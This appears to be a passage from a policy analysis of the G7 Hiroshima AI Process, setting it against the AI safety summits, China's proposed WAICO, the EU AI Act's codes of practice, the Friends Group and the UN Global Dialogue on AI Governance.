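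Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) reports that Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him to reconsider the invitation to China. Japan, the United States and the EU also resisted it, according to Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a brief summary of a news report. If that summary is accurate, some G7 members would have preferred a guest list closer to the G7's own.

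Britain dealt with the problem by holding a broad meeting and a narrow one at the same summit. China joined the broad group, which agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. On the second day Britain convened governments that it called "like-minded". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), eleven of them, counting the EU, reached a non-binding agreement with leading AI companies on testing models. China was not among the eleven, but it said that it had attended a ministerial meeting that day even though it was not on Britain's list, according to *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023), a Reuters report. Cuéllar's statement that China had signed a commitment on testing before release seems to confuse the two agreements.

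Seoul had a similar inner group. The leaders' Seoul Declaration was limited to the G7 and a few partners, so China's absence from it is weak evidence of a change in Beijing's position. China also did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which had much wider backing and is the better comparison with the Bletchley Declaration.

China's absence from the Seoul ministerial statement was a loss for the summit track, but the G7 did not gain from it, since China could not sign on to the G7 process instead. Chinese participation in the summits also continued. A Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and China signed the Paris statement nine months later. Ireland was also missing from the ministerial statement, so a country's absence does not always signal protest.

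The difference in membership looks more like a division of roles than a rivalry. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, a policymaker familiar with the talks explains that the G7 Code was meant to establish a common language among allies and then bring in more countries. Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, note that the United States had long preferred to work through the G7, the OECD and GPAI. They took China's agreement at Bletchley as a sign that broader forums might succeed if they kept to safety and security. The G7 agreed detailed rules for companies, while the larger Bletchley group agreed a short statement about the dangers of AI. Britain seems to have arrived at this arrangement despite its allies' doubts rather than through a common plan.

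China's proposals are a clearer case of competition. In July 2025 China announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed body with 14 other AI governance bodies and texts. They scored each on its priorities, adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. A second score measures breadth of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state.

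| Initiative | Priorities (negative = rights and safety) | Breadth of membership |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| Seoul summit | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| China's proposed organisation | +2.0 | 1.00 |

The scores place the G7 and the summits on the same side of the main divide, though they depend on the researchers' reading of founding documents, and China's organisation was still only a proposal in June 2026. Guey and colleagues call China's move competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones. That description does not fit Bletchley, because Britain belonged to the G7 and was helping to produce its Code while it organised the summit.

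### Paris and Kananaskis

If the tracks had been rivals, trouble in one should have helped the other. The events of 2025 allow a rough check.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement at the Paris summit in February, but nothing in their reported reasons suggests that either government wanted to move the work to the G7. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives those reasons. Britain said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Observers attributed the American refusal partly to language on diversity and inclusion. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The organisers also gave safety little room, and people presenting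 work on company safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city.

G7 leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025 and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity, which mainly covers growth, adoption and energy. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the statement never uses the word "safety", though a word count is a crude measure. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that the governance of leading models was mostly absent from the discussions, although Canada and Britain did agree a partnership between their AI institutes. The Hiroshima process continued, with the OECD collecting its first reports at the time, but the leaders had largely turned to other aspects of AI.

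Other forums changed too. According to Kraus, AI companies signed a pledge on election risks at the 2024 Munich Security Conference, let it expire, and did not replace it at the next conference. NATO adopted plans to bring in new technology faster and accept some additional risk. Rivalry between the G7 and the AI summits cannot explain these changes, so a cause common to all of these forums is more likely.

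Kraus considers the change of American administration very important. The Trump administration complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". Governments that wanted good relations with Washington had reason to avoid the subject.

American policy was one of several causes. In late 2023 France, which has a leading developer in Mistral AI, joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models. Csernatoni warned in October 2024, a month before the American election, that the French summit had played down safety. Chatham House adds that middle powers are less willing to accept strict governance because they worry about losing access to frontier technology.

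The same few governments dominated both tracks, so a change in their priorities weakened both at once. This is a problem for the argument that several forums provide redundancy, because a second forum is a useful backup only if it can keep working when the first one stalls.

### Evian and the possibility of real competition

The G7 returned to frontier AI at Evian, France, in June 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working lunch. Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026) reports that, days earlier, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models and the company had taken the models offline. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous, but called the reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist".

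*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) states that the leaders agreed to share data and work towards impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. It also describes reports of an American-led "trusted partner" programme, connected with the allies' demand for wider access to leading models. China would be outside this framework. Bitter concludes that the G7 had made itself the main forum for coordination between advanced economies and the most powerful AI companies.

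According to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman pushed for an international forum to help set global standards for testing models. If the G7 built such a forum, it would compete with the summit track, which had specialised in testing and evaluation. It could take authority and company participation away from the summits and the network of AI safety institutes they had started. But the network could also do the forum's technical work, in which case the two tracks would be complements again.

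The immediate pressure at Evian, however, came from dependence on American technology, not from dissatisfaction with the summits. Sceptics quoted by Politico doubted whether the United States should lead on the standards. Even if the G7 gained authority this way, the Hiroshima AI Process might not, because a forum on model testing could operate without the Code or the OECD's questionnaire.

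## A bridge or one forum among many

Supporters of the Hiroshima AI Process see it as a bridge across two gaps. One is inside the G7, between the EU's binding law and the mostly voluntary American approach, and the other is between the G7 and the rest of the world. It counts as a bridge across either gap here if it has members on both sides, its content fits the rules on both sides, and people on both sides use it. Inside the G7, it does fairly well on membership and content, although the EU does not accept the Hiroshima Code in place of its own rules. Outside the G7, it has many supporters, but they have promised very little.

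### The argument from membership

In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) make the fullest case for the G7 as a connector, based on premises about participation, economic weight and democracy.

The case for the G7 as a bridge rests on its members' participation in all the other main initiatives, namely the AI summits, the UN advisory body and the Council of Europe treaty. This is not quite accurate for the UN body, whose members served in a personal capacity rather than as state representatives. The larger problem is that the summits include every G7 country as well as China and Brazil, so on membership alone they are the better bridge. The OECD also has every G7 country as a member, and unlike the G7 it has a permanent staff.

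Habuka and Socol de la Osa then point to the G7 countries' economic weight, putting their share of world GDP at about 26.4 percent. That looks too low, since the United States alone produces about a quarter at market exchange rates. They also note that most global companies developing advanced AI are based in the G7. The list of companies that first made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments supports this, with 11 of the 16 from G7 countries. But nine of those 11 are American, so this mainly shows that rules for advanced AI need the US government's agreement. The best part of the argument is that the G7 is one of the few small groups in which the United States and the EU both take part, though this helps only while the US government wants common rules.

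The premise about democracy is the weakest. Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that because the G7, unlike the UN or the summits, consists of democracies, its process can be a foundation for human rights and the rule of law as well as for safety. Shared values may explain how the G7 agreed on a detailed code within months. But they give China, which has no part in the process, no reason to adopt the code, and they may not appeal to much of the Global South either.

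Countries are also less neatly divided by values than they would have to be for the argument to hold. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examines national statements at a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did the statement from Japan, which had started the Hiroshima process.

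### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, gives the best-known figures on participation. It compared seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that only the seven G7 members had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none.

Only G7 countries could have joined all seven initiatives, because one was a 2023 statement by G7 ministers. The other six were the OECD and G20 principles on AI, a GPAI declaration, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Two more countries had joined six initiatives, which must be all those open to them. Without the G7 statement, nine countries would have joined every initiative, so the G7's position was less special than the figure suggests.

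The other figure, 118 countries that had joined none of the initiatives, is more robust. It would stay the same without the G7 statement, because every G7 country had also joined another initiative. Nearly all of the 118 countries are in three of the UN's regional groups.

| UN regional group | Countries | Joined none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
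| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The advisory body's count leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which have far wider backing. It therefore measures exclusion from the smaller groups, not from all discussion of AI.

Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* disputes the UN's pessimistic reading of the figures. It argues that G7 members naturally took the lead because AI had advanced furthest in their countries. That is a fair defence of moving first, but it does not show how to include the other 118 countries. The advisory body considered whether outsiders could join existing efforts, including the Hiroshima process, but doubted that this would bring representation and legitimacy quickly enough.

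### The Code and European law

If binding law had drawn on the Code, that would be good evidence that the Code's content suits both sides of the gap within the G7. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, an early 2024 paper funded by Japan's government, reports that members of the European Parliament who helped draft the EU's AI Act told CSIS the Code had directly inspired some sections of the Act. The paper gives Article 52 as an example.

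The article number is misleading because the European Commission's 2021 draft already had an Article 52, which required that people be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. The sentence CSIS quotes is about codes of practice for general-purpose models. It comes from *Article 52e* (2024), a separate provision in the February 2024 text that became Article 56 in the final Act.

So the claim has to be about codes of practice, and we can roughly check it against the drafting history. EU institutions wanted rules for general-purpose AI before the G7 had a code. The Council, which represents the member states, had proposed an Article 4b on general-purpose systems, and the Parliament an Article 28b on foundation models. Two things then happened in November 2023, within a month of the Code's publication.

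France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the Hiroshima principles. Developers would have to publish model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limits, but would face no sanctions at first.

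On 28 November, the Council's presidency offered a compromise in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It kept binding duties for general-purpose models but let companies show compliance by following an approved code of practice. Providers of the riskiest models would help draw up these codes, "taking into account international approaches". The compromise did not name the Hiroshima process, though that phrase would cover it.

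The timing fits the lawmakers' account, and the three governments' paper shows that negotiators had the G7 text in mind. But those governments used it to argue for lighter regulation. They also cited Article 69 of the draft Act, which already provided for voluntary codes, so the idea of such codes had a source within the EU. The G7 Code probably made codes of practice easier to accept, but it did not give the EU the idea of regulating general-purpose models.

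The presidency's text also required developers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The Code includes a similar action and condition. The influence is hard to isolate here too, because the companies' earlier pledges to the White House also covered watermarking.

It matters more to companies whether following the Code counts towards compliance with the Act. The lawmakers told CSIS they hoped a more developed Code would give companies a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a company following the Code had met the EU's codes of practice. CSIS thought the existing text was too vague for this and urged the G7 to fill it out by February 2025. The G7 focused on the reporting framework instead, and the EU published its own code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025.

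Habuka and Socol de la Osa found the Code highly compatible with the national frameworks of G7 members. The earlier CSIS report on the process makes much the same argument and lists ways a voluntary code can matter without a formal link to the law. Companies may treat it as a standard of good governance or refer to it in contracts, and courts may consider it when deciding liability. These effects are plausible, and a company can reuse some of its paperwork, as Anthropic and Microsoft did. But a company saves much more work when a regulator agrees to accept the same document than when the content is only similar.

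The gap within the G7 remains, although it is less clear-cut than it was. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But California has a law with public reporting provisions for frontier developers, and the June restrictions on Anthropic's latest models were compulsory. A company now faces binding rules on both sides of the Atlantic, and the Code replaces none of them.

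### The Friends Group

The Friends Group is the G7's main attempt to reach other countries. It began in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, mostly OECD members. By March 2026 it had 66, and a separate Partners Community had 38 companies and other organisations. The World Economic Forum (2025) presents the Hiroshima process as a flexible path for countries that are still building AI institutions, letting them align with shared principles before they pass laws. This could be useful to a government with few specialists and no AI law.

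Countries that join the group take on few obligations. *Supporters* (2025), the official membership page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process and lists no other condition. It doesn't require members to write the Code into law or ask their companies for reports.

Attendance at the group's second in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, gives some idea of how active the members are. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that 34 of the 66 members took part, with Brazil as an observer and the OECD and World Bank as co-hosts. Nine countries sent ministers or officials of similar rank, and Japan was the only G7 country among them.

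Cambodia and Laos were also among the nine. Neither had signed the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul Ministerial Statement, so here the G7 track has reached further than the summits did in 2023 and 2024. But Laos is a one-party state, and its membership is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared democratic values hold the process together. It also suggests that the group can grow quickly partly because supporting a "spirit" requires so little of members.

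At the end of the meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced an action plan for the year. Everything in it is voluntary. The main projects are:

- workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the reporting framework, led by the OECD, Japan and Thailand;
- seminars and websites on AI governance, with leaders that include Egypt, Singapore, Google and Anthropic;
- a study of how the Hiroshima process fits with members' own frameworks, led by Japan, Singapore and a South Korean preparatory school;
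- training and the exchange of examples of AI use, including courses in Japan run with the World Bank.

The plan doesn't commit members to legislation or set a target for company reports. Among governments, only Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt lead any of the projects. Several of the company entries describe things the companies were already doing. Anthropic's entry, for instance, lists its Transparency Hub, its Responsible Scaling Policy and its reports to the OECD.

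The most promising item is the study of interoperability, as part of which Singapore and Japan plan to compare the Hiroshima Code with the AI governance guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). A company in Malaysia or Indonesia could then see which parts of its work help it follow both. A bridge would do this in practice, though the comparison would help much more once a regulator relied on it.

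Company reports are a firmer measure of use, and they show little uptake among leading developers outside the G7. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published no reports from the five original Seoul signatories based outside the G7.

### Other candidates for the job

The OECD does much of the connecting work credited to the G7. It runs the reporting framework and helps to host the Friends Group. CSIS recommended this arrangement in 2024 because the G7 has no permanent staff. It thought the OECD could bring the Code first to other market democracies and then, through GPAI, to countries such as Brazil and India. The OECD also has a better record of winning agreement across political divides. In 2019 the G20, which includes China, adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's, and the Hiroshima Code has never gained such broad support. But the OECD had no mandate to monitor the Code until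 the G7 gave it one, so the two are better seen as partners than as rivals for the connecting role.

The network of AI safety institutes could connect governments more closely than shared principles do if its members accepted one another's test results. But the network writes no rules for companies, and most of its early members were also in the G7. The position of its American member is also uncertain. Brookings notes that the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with five leading developers, but that the June 2026 order gives its parent agency only a consultative role in the new scheme for pre-release access.

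No other forum matches the UN for breadth. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk! gives attendance as more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Either country total is more than twice the Friends Group's membership.

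The meeting's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, which is a much weaker thing than a negotiated agreement. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw countries converging:

- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks;
- the need to close gaps in computing power, data and skills;
- respect for human rights, especially the protection of children;
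- cooperation to make existing initiatives more coherent and complementary, with the UN as a place to meet.

The third is generous, given how many delegations left human rights out of their statements. According to EJIL: Talk!, access to technology is the only recurring theme that could produce real commitments. Brookings reports that in consultations for the dialogue, governments ranked building up countries' capacities first, while nearly every other group of participants ranked safety first. A forum whose members agree mainly on access to AI will not easily replace the Code and the Seoul commitments on dangerous capabilities.

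The UN's new scientific panel may be more of a bridge. It published a preliminary report just before the Geneva meeting. Participants in a July discussion convened by Brookings thought the report's list of risks was close to the one in the summit track's scientific report, with both covering biological threats and job disruption. Both reports also found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. A shared account of the risks would give governments outside the G7 a starting point that was not written for them by a small group of countries.

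One participant in that discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's, coordinating existing institutions instead of producing new frameworks. EJIL: Talk! likewise calls the dialogue a "potentially connective space" beside the G7, the G20 and the OECD. The obstacle is American opposition. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* calls a 2025 American statement at the Security Council a sharper break with earlier policy than the refusal to sign in Paris. The dialogue's future is also unsettled. It meets again in New York in May 2027, and Brookings' participants understood its mandate to cover only that one further session.

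Meanwhile, 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish China's alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, Brookings reports. Participants in the discussion noted that no Western country was among them. This makes the second gap harder to bridge. The Friends Group can recruit undecided governments to the G7's side, but it has no way to bring the two sides together.

### Japan's plan to host a summit

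Japan, which has done most to promote the Hiroshima process, also wants a role in the summit series. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that she intended to host an AI summit in Japan "at the earliest opportunity" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). She also promised to bring more countries from the Global South into the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, and welcomed an Indian company to its circle of partners. Switzerland will host the 2027 summit, according to CEPA's *AI summitry growth beats safety*, so if the meetings stay annual, Japan would have to wait until at least 2028.

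A government that saw the summits as a threat to its own process would be unlikely to ask to host one. As host, Japan would have a large say over the agenda and could press governments to call on companies, in the summit text, to use the reporting framework. That would link the two tracks more firmly than the supportive words at Seoul did. Prestige is surely also part of the attraction. The New Delhi summit drew the presidents of France, Brazil and Switzerland and the UN Secretary-General, and the Friends Group has not been able to gather such an audience in Tokyo.
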